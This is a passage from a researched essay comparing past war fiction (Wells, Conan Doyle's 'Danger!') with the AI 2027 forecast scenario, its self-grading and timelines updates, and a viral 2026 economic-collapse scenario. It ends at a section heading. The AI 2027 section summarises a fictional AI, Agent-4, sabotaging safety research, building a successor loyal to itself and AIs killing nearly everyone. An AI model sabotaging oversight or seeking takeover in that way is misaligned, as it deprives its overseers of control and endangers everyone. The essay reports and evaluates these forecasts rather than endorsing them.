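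The problem does not show when a machine will arrive, however. Wells judged that by how clumsy the current models looked, so he predicted the aeroplane and the atomic bomb too late and expected nothing of the submarine. But he overestimated the effects of the machines he imagined. His ironclads win a war in a morning and his air fleets bring down civilisation. A fiction writer can have the machines ready in the right numbers on the first day and skip the years of building them, training crews and finding out what breaks.

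Wells also had a reason to ignore how the defence would adapt. If the beaten army in *The Land Ironclads* had a few months to widen its trenches and move its guns, the story would return to the deadlock it started from, with tanks added, which is close to what happened in 1917. In *The War in the Air* and *The World Set Free*, both sides have the new weapon, but Wells left out the caution this can produce. The United States and the Soviet Union each had enough atomic bombs to fight the war he described, and they did not fight it partly because each feared retaliation.

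### What Leo Szilard took from the novel

The best-known claim that a Wells story changed history concerns Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who was the first person to think seriously about a nuclear chain reaction. Szilard had read *The World Set Free* in Berlin in 1932. In *Reminiscences* (1968), which his widow helped to edit from tapes, he said the book made a great impression on him, but he regarded it as fiction and it "didn't start me thinking" about whether such things could happen.

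A newspaper report in September 1933 started Szilard thinking. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed talk of industrial-scale atomic power as moonshine. Szilard was considering this as he crossed a London street, and he realized that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could keep a reaction going.

Szilard began filing patent applications on 12 March 1934, and five days later he sent some pages of Wells to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of a British electrical firm. In the accompanying letter, which survives in his correspondence with the General Electric Company (1934), he wrote, "Of course, all this is moonshine," borrowing Rutherford's word, but he suspected that the writers' forecast might prove more accurate than the scientists'.

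Szilard did credit Wells for his decision to assign his chain-reaction patent to the Admiralty to keep it secret, because he knew from Wells what such a reaction would mean. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, finds neither a bomb nor a workable reactor in the patent. Szilard had no element that would behave as he needed, and much of the scheme relies on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. Keeping the patent secret therefore withheld nothing that anyone could have used, though Wellerstein thinks the work prepared Szilard to see at once what was missing.

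When Szilard heard in January 1939 that Otto Hahn had discovered that uranium splits, everything Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me", and he pressed other physicists not to publish. Enrico Fermi, who had independently thought of the chain reaction, put the chance of one at ten per cent and saw no need for alarm. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. The French group published in March, and the Americans soon followed.

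Fermi's independent work makes it likely that physicists would have developed the bomb without Szilard, and so without Wells. The novel does seem to have made Szilard take the danger seriously sooner. In the summer of 1939, his fear of a German bomb led him to Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt helped start the American uranium project. In 1945, with Germany beaten, Szilard warned that using the bomb might begin an arms race with Russia, and he organised a petition against dropping it on Japanese cities. More than fifty scientists in Chicago signed the first version, a month before Hiroshima.

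## Conan Doyle's "Danger!", 1914

In July 1914 the Strand Magazine printed Arthur Conan Doyle's "Danger!", a story in which eight submarines starve Britain into surrender in about five weeks. Wells had thought submarines were useless, but Conan Doyle wrote the story as a warning about them. He reprinted it near the end of the war in *Danger! and Other Stories* (Conan Doyle, 1918), with a preface on how well it had predicted events.

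The narrator is Captain John Sirius of Norland, an invented country and one of the smallest powers in Europe. Norland has quarrelled with Britain over a colonial frontier and has forty-eight hours to give way. The king is ready to sign when Sirius asks for the navy's eight submarines. He leaves the other warships in harbour, where the British destroy them within a week. When the king assumes that he will attack the British battleships, Sirius replies that he would never go near one, because it might injure him. He plans to attack the ships carrying food to Britain instead.

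### How eight boats starve a country

Conan Doyle built the plot on figures. In the story Britain imports four-fifths of its food, which was about right for wheat but too high for food overall. The war begins in April, and corn sown then will not be ready for five months. The newest of Captain Sirius's submarines each carry eighteen small torpedoes instead of eight large ones, so they can stay out longer. They refit at a retired confectioner's villa on a lonely stretch of coast, because the enemy will watch every port. Sirius lets small steamers pass because they carry too little food to feed a great country. On his first day he sinks five ships totaling about 50,000 tons at the mouth of the Thames. When he goes home for supplies a fortnight after sailing, the totals he gives for his eight boats add up to 74 ships.

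Captain Sirius measures success by the price of wheat, which he reads in captured newspapers. The price rises from 35 shillings to 52 within days, then to 66, 84 and finally 100. The submarines cannot stop every ship, but they frighten the rest. Insurance becomes so expensive that the poor cannot afford the food that does arrive, and ships unload in the west of Ireland, where food is cheaper than ever. The government takes over the food supply and distributes it, but too late. Mobs murder officials, more than 50,000 civilians die, and Britain makes peace.

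The weakest step in the story is the panic among shipowners. The Auckland Star's *The Paper Blockade* (1915) gives Admiralty figures showing that about 700 ships reached British ports in a single week of February 1915. At that rate, 74 sinkings in a fortnight would be about one arrival in twenty, although Sirius picks the biggest ships. Britain could go hungry only if many of the other captains stayed away. Nobody in the story thinks of having the government carry most of the war risk on ships, which Britain began doing in August 1914 and which helped to keep them sailing.

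The story ends with an imaginary article in The Times that sets out Conan Doyle's policy demands. Britain should dig two railway tunnels under the Channel, pay or protect farmers so that they grow more food, and build cargo submarines. The tunnels would bring in food landed at Marseilles if France was neutral or friendly. The BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* reports that the Commons was about to debate a tunnel when the murder at Sarajevo took place, and the debate was never held. In his 1918 preface Conan Doyle admitted that a tunnel would not have helped much with food in the war that came, though it would have freed the ships carrying troops. A German cargo submarine did reach Baltimore in 1916, but the idea was not developed further. Growing more food at home was the most useful of the three proposals, and in 1917 the government guaranteed farmers a minimum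 price for wheat and oats and had them plough up grassland.

### What the naval experts said

The Strand sent the story to naval experts and printed their replies after it. Seven of the experts were admirals, and the longest reply came from Fred T. Jane, who edited the reference book *Fighting Ships* (Johnson 2014, *Conan Doyle on the Eve of World War One*). The Weekly Dispatch's *Stolen Blockade Plan* reprinted eight of the replies in February 1915, and some are friendly. Frank Bullen, who wrote sea stories, thought such an attack "eminently probable", and Admiral Seymour thought that submarines might do all this with very good luck. The Riddle of the Sands' page *Great Britain and the Next War* is therefore wrong to say that all the experts scorned the story.

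The technical objections were mostly sound in 1914. Admiral Domvile doubted that a submarine could stay at sea so long without refuelling. Admiral Henderson said that it would take far more boats to do even part of the damage, and Jane did not think the submarine was "yet capable" of it. But Conan Doyle had set the story some years ahead for this reason, so objections about what submarines could do in 1914 only partly answered it. The narrator says his older boats were the latest thing in 1915, and the first later year that fits the weekdays in the story is 1920.

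The journalist Arnold White agreed that food was Britain's weak point but expected the threat to come from a great power with sea trade of its own to guard. It did come from a great power, but by 1915 the British navy had driven Germany's merchant ships off the oceans, so Germany had little trade left to protect. Henderson correctly predicted that sinking neutral ships would backfire on the attacker. Germany went ahead despite this risk, and the United States declared war two months after Germany began sinking neutral ships without restriction.

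The moral objections failed as predictions, because whether submarine captains deserved to hang had no bearing on whether a government would order them to sink merchant ships. Admiral Penrose Fitzgerald did not believe that any civilised nation would torpedo unarmed merchant ships, and Churchill had told Admiral Fisher much the same early in 1914. Henderson thought that officers who sank neutral ships could be shot, and Jane wanted to hang them without trial.

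The experts had a reason for their confidence. By long custom, a warship could stop and search a merchant ship but had to see the crew to safety. In *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine* (1996), Price explains that a submarine had no spare men to take over a captured ship, no room for prisoners, and little protection on the surface. The experts concluded from this that submarines would leave merchant ships alone, but Conan Doyle concluded that they would ignore the rules. Both had little experience to go on, because a submarine had sunk a ship in war only once, in the American Civil War.

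### The real campaign, 1915 to 1918

On 4 February 1915 the German Admiralty declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. In the declaration, printed in *New York Times Current History* (1915), it warned that from 18 February German forces would destroy every enemy merchant ship there, even if they could not save the people on board, and that neutral ships would also be in danger.

In the first week, German submarines sank seven ships. Jane estimated that Germany had about twenty submarines to spare, with four torpedoes each. If half of the eighty torpedoes missed and each ship took two hits, they would sink about twenty ships before going home. On 13 March the Auckland Star concluded that England had "nothing whatever to fear". Jane's estimate was reasonable for one voyage by one small fleet, but Germany could send the submarines out again and build more. They could also use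 their guns, as Sirius's captains do in "Danger!" to save torpedoes.

In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them American. Germany then restricted its attacks for most of the next two years. In February 1917 it began attacking all shipping bound for Britain without warning, and by the end of April its submarines had sunk 1,845,000 tons, according to the BBC. Estimates for April alone, the worst month of the war for shipping losses, range from about 830,000 to 880,000 tons. Price reports that submarines were sinking one in four ships entering the war zone and that Britain had six weeks' food left.

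Convoys, which began in May, turned the campaign in Britain's favor. A submarine's crew could see only a few miles, so thirty ships sailing together were hardly easier to find than one, and the rest of the sea was left empty. A captain who found a convoy usually had time for one attack before the escorts came after him. Fewer than one in a hundred ships in the ocean convoys were sunk. By November monthly losses were little more than a third of April's, and Britain could still feed itself and fight.

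Conan Doyle therefore had the mechanism right, along with several details that he later listed with pride, such as zigzagging merchant ships and submarines that spend the night on a sandy seabed. He was badly wrong about numbers and speed. According to German History in Documents and Images, Germany deployed 380 submarines during the war. They sank 6,394 ships, or about seventeen each in more than four years, while Sirius's boats average nine each in a fortnight.

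He also failed to foresee convoys, the countermeasure that mattered most. His British warships hunt submarines and string a line of torpedo boats across the Straits of Dover, which Sirius compares to laying a plank across a stream to stop eels. Conan Doyle was right about the hunting patrols, which achieved little in the real war as well. But none of his warships escorts a food ship. Convoys needed no new invention, since the navy had used them against Napoleon, but the Admiralty itself resisted them until the spring of 1917. In his preface Conan Doyle "most thankfully" admitted that he had not foreseen the navy's energy and ingenuity.

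Conan Doyle was also wrong about troopships. He argued in The Times in December 1913 that submarines made it gravely risky to send an army abroad, but in August 1914 the British army crossed to France without losing a transport. Had he been right, the German landing that Le Queux's readers feared would have been just as risky. In the story, Norland's prices hardly change when the British seize its ports, because it can trade with its neighbours by rail, but Germans went hungry during the war even though their country had railways too.

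Conan Doyle had made a better forecast in an essay, "Great Britain and the Next War", which Price dates to February 1913. He wrote that he could not imagine submarines cutting off most of Britain's food, but he expected them to raise food prices a good deal, cause some privation and create trouble with other countries. That is close to what happened in 1917. In "Danger!", he turned the privation into a surrender because the story needed an ending.

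### Did the story give Germany the idea?

On the day the blockade began, The Times published *Six Weeks with the Enemy* (1915), an account of opinion in Germany by an anonymous "Neutral Observer". When he asked well-informed Germans about the submarine plan, one replied, "We had the idea ready-made for us in England," meaning "Danger!" The Weekly Dispatch repeated the claim three days later. In 1917, according to the BBC, the German navy secretary told parliament that Conan Doyle had been the only prophet of the economic war.

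This is poor evidence that the story influenced the plan. The Times's witness was unnamed, and nothing shows that he had a part in naval planning. Admiral Tirpitz, head of the German navy office, had already suggested the blockade in an interview with an American news agency in November 1914. *The Blockade of Britain*, a newspaper report from August 1915, quotes him as saying that Britain wanted to starve Germany and that Germany could "play the same game" by torpedoing ships. He would have known that Britain imported its food without reading the story. Conan Doyle's biographer Daniel Stashower, whom the BBC cites, also thinks it unlikely that the story helped the enemy, but sees why German propagandists would want people to believe that it had.

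The same Times article suggests that the story had a more modest influence. The observer heard Germans repeatedly mention it "in defence of the blockade". Sirius is brave and polite, and he argues that starving a country is no worse than starving a besieged town. A German who wanted to justify the campaign could point out that a famous British author had already made that argument.

Conan Doyle answered at once in The New York Times' *Doyle Doesn't Fear Submarine Raids* (1915), calling it "very painful" that anyone should turn his work against his own country. He said he had written about future submarines, and Britain would have been in serious danger if the war had come five years later, but the current blockade could have no serious effect. He was right about 1915, but the danger came after two more years instead of five. His 1918 preface leaves out this opinion and describes the prediction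 as fulfilled "even down to the smallest details".

In the preface, Conan Doyle also dates the story earlier than he had before. He says he wrote it about eighteen months before the war, which would be early 1913. But in an October 1914 letter to the Daily Mail, *Sir Arthur Conan Doyle about Danger!*, he said he wrote it in spring 1914, and he told the Weekly Dispatch the same in February 1915. His biographers disagree about the date, and Price favours late 1913 or after. The two earlier statements are more trustworthy, because he made them within a year of spring 1914 and the preface's date makes him look more far-sighted. He may have confused the story with his 1913 essay.

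The story came too late to serve as a warning, because even if ministers had believed it, they could not have dug a tunnel in a month. The historian Duncan Redford told the BBC that the story also failed as propaganda, because the British did not believe that an enemy would attack non-combatants.

### Why a narrow story did better

"Danger!" assumes much less than a story about a whole war. *The Great War of 189–* depended on guesses about alliances, campaigns and battles, any of which could be wrong. Conan Doyle's story needs only a country that depends on imported food and an enemy willing to sink the ships that bring it. The real war had both, so the story could describe the danger correctly even if it got the enemy's size, the cause of the quarrel and the year wrong.

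The enemy in "Danger!" also thinks about what the British will do. When British ships shelter in a French harbour, Sirius sinks them there. When others go round the north of Ireland, he sends his four older boats to meet them, and after an armed liner sinks one of his submarines, he stops using his gun on the largest ships. In Chesney's story the invaders have a secret weapon and the British simply lose. The British in "Danger!" at least reroute ships, arm liners and offer farmers a bounty, but the war ends before these measures can work. Conan Doyle knew they would work in time, and has Sirius admit that Britain would never let itself be caught that way again.

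The figures also made the story easy to correct. Henderson could say that eight boats were too few and still have accepted everything else. With a hundred boats and a few months instead of five weeks, "Danger!" comes close to what happened in the spring of 1917, except that Britain did not surrender. Changing the numbers would not correct *The Invasion of 1910* in the same way, because its plot requires the Germans to cross the North Sea without meeting the British fleet.

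## AI 2027 and its record so far

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI progress from 2022 to 2026. He correctly predicted that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run and that governments would put sweeping controls on exports of AI chips. He also correctly predicted that models would do better when they wrote out their reasoning and when they used more computing power on each answer. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) calls the story "surprisingly successful", though it also says the story got many things wrong.

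Kokotajlo's own team made that judgement and chose the examples. Some of his other guesses were too slow. For example, he predicted that AI programs would match expert players at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero came close in 2022. He also expected AI to make propaganda far more powerful, but the blog Second Thoughts quotes a member of the AI 2027 team conceding that it "hasn't been as effective as feared". Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people. In a 2025 introduction that a forum user, Manuel, reposted, he says he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

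### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI and then founded a small research group, the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and did it again. For 2025 and 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, training methods and test scores. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments, companies or AI systems, and took comments from more than 100 people. They say that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that the story recommends nothing. They compare the task to predicting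 how a third world war in 2027 would go, but say superhuman AI is even less like anything in the past.

The forecasts influenced the plot less than a reader might think. In AXRP's episode *50* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Lifland said that the team finished its forecast of computing power early and put it straight into the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later. By then, moving the plot by a year or two would have required extensive rewriting, so the team mainly used these forecasts to explain dates it already had. The story's overall timing came from Kokotajlo's median (the date by which he gave AGI an even chance of arriving) when they began writing in early 2024. His median had moved to 2028 by the time they published. Chesney also settled the main point of his story before working out the details,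 but he did so to promote a reform, whereas the AI 2027 team kept its dates because its long draft was hard to change.

### The story and its two endings

The main character is OpenBrain, an invented American company that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Its Chinese competitor is DeepCent.

- In mid-2025 the first AI agents go on sale. They are unreliable and few people use them, but coding agents begin to change programmers' work.
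- In early 2026 OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 to speed up its own research. By the middle of the year China is pooling its AI researchers and building a huge data centre at a nuclear power station.
- In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which never stops training. In February Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- In March Agent-3 can write code better than any person. By June most of the people at OpenBrain have nothing useful to add.
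- Later in 2027 the company finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging research meant to keep AI under control. An employee leaks a memo about this to the New York Times.

A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to go on. China is only a few months behind.

In the race ending, the company continues development, and Agent-4 designs a successor to serve Agent-4's aims. The new AI advises the government and directs the building of robot factories. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace between the two countries on terms that suit them, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company uses its few months' lead to develop a safer way of building AI. The method works, though the company can't be sure of that, and the American AI stays loyal to its makers.

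Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write a slowdown that did not rest on solving the alignment problem in two or three months, but could not make the international politics believable. The team admits that its good ending therefore depends on luck. Lifland also puts the chance that an AI in control would kill everyone at under 50 per cent, because keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. So a principal author thinks the story's most shocking event would probably not happen even after a takeover.

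### AI that speeds up AI research

The plot depends on AI helping to build better AI. AI 2027 measures this with a multiplier for progress in training methods. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and 10 in June.

The pace of research rises more slowly than the amount of labour. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of research, because experiments still need computer time and each extra programmer adds less than the one before. Better methods account for about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate. AI 2027 estimates that multiplying the pace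 of research by 10 makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast.

To estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, the team began with measurements of AI models' time horizons by METR, a group that tests the models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the coding tasks that the model can usually finish. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024. The team started from 30 minutes and estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a little over a working year, about twelve doublings away. At four months each, those doublings would take four years and end in the spring of 2029. But the team assumed that each doubling would be 15 per cent easier than the last. If that means 15 per cent quicker, they would take 23 months and end in March 2027, when Agent-3 appears in the story.

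That one assumption moves the forecast about two years earlier. It also means that any number of doublings would take less than 27 months, so the formula reaches an infinite time horizon in the summer of 2027. The team made the assumption because they expected AI to speed up the research itself, and because for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. A reader who finds these reasons weak can accept all of METR's data and still expect the superhuman coder about two years later.

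### The authors grade themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed the 2025 part of the story in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026). They compared how fast each measure was moving with its pace in the story, and found that overall the world was going at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A plain average of the fifteen predictions would have given 75 per cent, but they rejected it because seven of the fifteen were about computing power.

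The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. In the story, the best score rose from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 per cent. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an earlier and more favourable assessment by a reader, counted a score of 82 per cent at the end of September and concluded that progress was only weeks late. Commenters objected that this score came from giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one, and that a delay of a month or more is large for a forecast that looked only four months ahead.

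Other people who follow AI closely made the same mistake. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that 421 surveyed forecasters expected a top score of 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 80.9. They were much further off on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year on an annualised basis, when the total was $30.4 billion. AI 2027 came closer with its forecast of $18 billion for the leading company, as OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

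The race between companies was much tighter than in the story. The AI Futures Project estimated that the leading American company was no more than two months ahead, though it had predicted a lead of three to nine months. A company with so short a lead can't slow down for as long as OpenBrain could without being overtaken.

The team also corrected its graph of time horizons, which had shown the wrong curve. Real progress was 66 per cent of the predicted speed when measured against the wrong curve, and 104 per cent when measured against a central curve from the team's model. Readers have to take the second figure partly on trust because the team chose the second curve after finding the error, though it did publish both figures.

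### The forecasts move back again

The team pushed its dates later during 2025, then brought them forward in April 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The milestone was now an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Based on new measurements from METR, both men shortened their assumed doubling time for time horizons from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, a personal judgement he made because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

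The same month, the forecasting company FutureSearch reviewed the scenario in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). Its forecasters had worked on the original timelines forecast with the AI 2027 team and had been the most cautious contributors, with a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder. They expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. One of them writes in the update that the scenario had felt "farfetched" but that many of its details now seemed "scarily close". Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws, an ability that came from general improvements in coding, as it does in the story. Anthropic then gave the model to only about 40 organisations.

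Another of FutureSearch's parallels between AI 2027 and real events is weaker. The US defence department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in 2025 and, after the company refused some of its terms, labelled it a supply chain risk. A judge blocked the label. In AI 2027, by contrast, the government draws closer to the leading company and sidelines individual employees who worry about safety. FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to grade, and it noticed that China had done little of what it does in the scenario. FutureSearch moved its own forecast by one year, to 2031.

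In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace of progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's. Kokotajlo uses such a figure to adjust the story's dates. The story has an automated coder about 21 months after publication, which at 75 per cent speed becomes 28 months, or the summer of 2027. The update also used a newer method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that they were already working twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean working at twenty times normal speed. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives the spring of 2028. The team's three methods agreed closely, but the team warned that it might have unintentionally chosen inputs to fit what it already believed.

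The August update also listed misses. The chapter "China Wakes Up" had not come true, because nobody had seen the Chinese government merge its AI projects. The largest error was in the forecast of public attention to AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought they might have picked a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A commenter answered that people who work on AI hear more about it, and that most of the public had ignored or dismissed even the July break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

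### November 2026

Early in November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic had removed some of the evidence from the public version. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already reached what its own safety policy calls dramatic acceleration.

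A few days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the world five months ahead of AI 2027. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given a speedup this large less than a 4 per cent chance by November. The whole team now expects that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace all of a company's human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

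The update depends heavily on one study of one company. If AI accounts for the same share of the increase at the bottom of METR's range, it is making progress only about 1.2 times as fast. But the team also tried several simpler calculations, most of which extend recent trends in Anthropic's research, and got dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. In February the speed-up of research was one of the story's worst results. Second Thoughts noted that by the team's own estimate it stood at 17 per cent of the prediction, and argued that test scores and data centres were keeping the overall figure as high as 65 per cent. Nine months later the speed-up is the main evidence that the story was too slow. Unlike revenue, it has to be estimated, so its grade will keep changing as the estimates do.

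Even a correct estimate would not prove the rest of the plot. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) takes the study as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then run away. Runaway progress depends on whether each improvement in AI leads to a larger one when computing power stays the same. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) reports that many people remain sceptical, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

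*AI 2027* said it recommended nothing, but its authors now want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, which they set out in July in a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the AI Futures Project. Because the team now advocates a policy, readers have a reason to check its forecasts against those of people with less at stake. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts over the previous 18 months and found that professional forecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little progress, while AI company leaders were almost the only ones who had expected slightly too much.

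### Claims due and claims still to come

Most of what people remember about AI 2027 has not had time to happen.

| Claim in AI 2027 | Date in the story | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China pools its AI researchers and chips | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| The leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue and is worth $2.5 trillion | 2026 | Due by the end of the month; AI companies' revenue had overtaken the story's figures |
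| AI makes progress in training methods 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | Due this month; METR's study suggests the world is ahead |
| China steals the leading model's weights | February 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI writes code better than the best engineers | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| AI makes progress in training methods ten times as fast | June 2027 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence, far better than the best people at every mental task | December 2027 | Not yet due |
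| AI kills nearly everyone, or people stay in control | 2030 | Not yet due |

Kokotajlo and colleagues warned in AI 2027 that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, because from then on AI would be changing the trends they had extended. So a good record to date mainly shows that they extended the trends well.

Among the stories written before 1914, "Danger!" is the closest in method to AI 2027, because its figures let the admirals say exactly what they doubted. AI 2027 also has a short horizon, like *The Great War of 189–*, but it has two endings where Chesney's story has one. The greatest difference is in how the predictions were graded. Conan Doyle passed over his mistaken opinion of 1915 when he graded his own work, whereas Lifland and Kokotajlo list their misses, including the embarrassing ones, and their spreadsheet lets others check the grades.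 But they are still grading themselves, and so far they have graded only the years that were easiest to predict.

### One year in the title

Many readers took the title "AI 2027" as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027, much as readers had misunderstood Bloch's word "impossible". When the team published, its members' median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, though some of them considered 2027 the most likely single year. The most likely year can be earlier than the median because something that might take two years could also take fifteen, and the possibility of long delays pulls the median later. The team added a note explaining this near the top of the page in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

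Lifland told AXRP that the name "AI 2027" had made people focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the median forecast. He still thinks the effect was good overall, because many readers came to see that AGI could arrive soon.

Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* objected that a story which gives every step its most likely date will usually run early, since a step can come only a little sooner than expected but may come much later. Lifland replied that the team had not simply chosen the most likely event each time. Under that method, a wild event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month would never appear, though it would probably happen within three years. The team therefore included some surprises, knowing each was unlikely. He gave the particular aims of the AI in the story a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. This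 is a sensible way to write, but it makes the story harder to read as a forecast, because guesses like that appear alongside a revenue figure the team would defend.

In 2025 a critic writing as titotal attacked the timelines model. Lifland accepted some of the technical points and changed the model, but rejected the argument that such work has little value. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. That person has to guess when AGI will come, so it is better to guess openly. This is a good argument for publishing probabilities, but a student who read only the story would find a single date.

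The team wrote two endings partly in response to this worry, since Lifland thought a single ending would make them look surer than they were. But the endings diverge only in late 2027, so they reflect uncertainty about the outcome but not about how fast AI improves. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. In August, a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* noticed that his and Kokotajlo's dates for AI better than any human expert were no closer together than before, which Lifland called "somewhat concerning". Another reader replied that forecasters should be free to differ, and that the others would deserve more scrutiny once one of them was clearly doing better on predictions that had come due.

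## Two AI scenarios that went viral in 2026

In 2026 two AI scenarios reached many people who don't follow AI forecasts. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", about an economic collapse, appeared on Sunday 22 February in the online newsletter of Citrini Research, a small investment-research firm. Its founder, James van Geelen, had built a following by seeing early how much investors could make from AI and weight-loss drugs. His co-author Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, supplied the idea. "Europe 2031", about the continent's decline, followed in June. In both stories AI does roughly what its owners want, and the harm comes from markets and governments.

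### From layoffs to mortgages

The story takes the form of a memo, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), in which an analyst looks back from 30 June 2028. Unemployment has just reached 10.2 per cent. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, is 38 per cent below its peak of October 2026. The crisis develops in five steps:

- In 2026 companies find that AI agents can write in weeks the software they used to rent, so they demand discounts. ServiceNow, which charges by the user, also loses 15 per cent of its licences when customers cut 15 per cent of their staff. It then lays off its own workers to pay for more AI.
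- In early 2027 shopping agents compare every price, and businesses that depended on people's habits and impatience, such as delivery apps and credit cards, lose income.
- By the middle of 2027 the country is in recession, because well-paid people have lost their jobs and stopped spending. A product manager on $180,000 now drives for Uber and earns $45,000. The best-paid tenth of Americans do more than half of all consumer spending, so losing 2 per cent of white-collar jobs cuts optional spending by 3 to 4 per cent.
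- That autumn, software companies that investment funds had bought with borrowed money stop repaying their loans. Life insurers hold many of these loans, and in November the stock market crashes.
- In 2028 house prices fall in San Francisco and Seattle, and lenders begin to doubt the country's $13 trillion of mortgages.

Each company in the scenario acts sensibly, but together they ruin their customers. Citrini Research calls this a feedback loop with "no natural brake". The memo names dozens of real companies and includes invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, much as *The Great War of 189–* used invented telegrams.

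### What share prices did on Monday

On 23 February, the next trading day, companies mentioned in the memo, including DoorDash, ServiceNow and Blackstone, fell especially sharply, according to *good things are good* (2026), a column that rejects the memo's economics. Linas reports in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* that IBM lost nearly 13 per cent and the investment firm KKR 9 per cent. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

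The evidence shows at most that the memo partly caused these falls in share prices. The memo doesn't mention IBM, so the largest fall is weak evidence of its influence. Investors had also been selling shares over AI worries for about a year, and Citrini Research chose companies that already looked exposed. ServiceNow might have fallen on any bad day for software stocks. DoorDash's fall is better evidence, because the threat AI might pose to a food-delivery app isn't obvious until someone explains it.

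Citrini Research wrote in the memo's preface, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." The next day, Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) ran under a headline that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". IBTimes UK also called the scenario a prediction in its headline, *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*. Citrini had made its disclaimer harder to remember by ending the memo with a call for investors to check how much of their portfolios rested on assumptions that "won't survive the decade".

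### Citadel Securities replies

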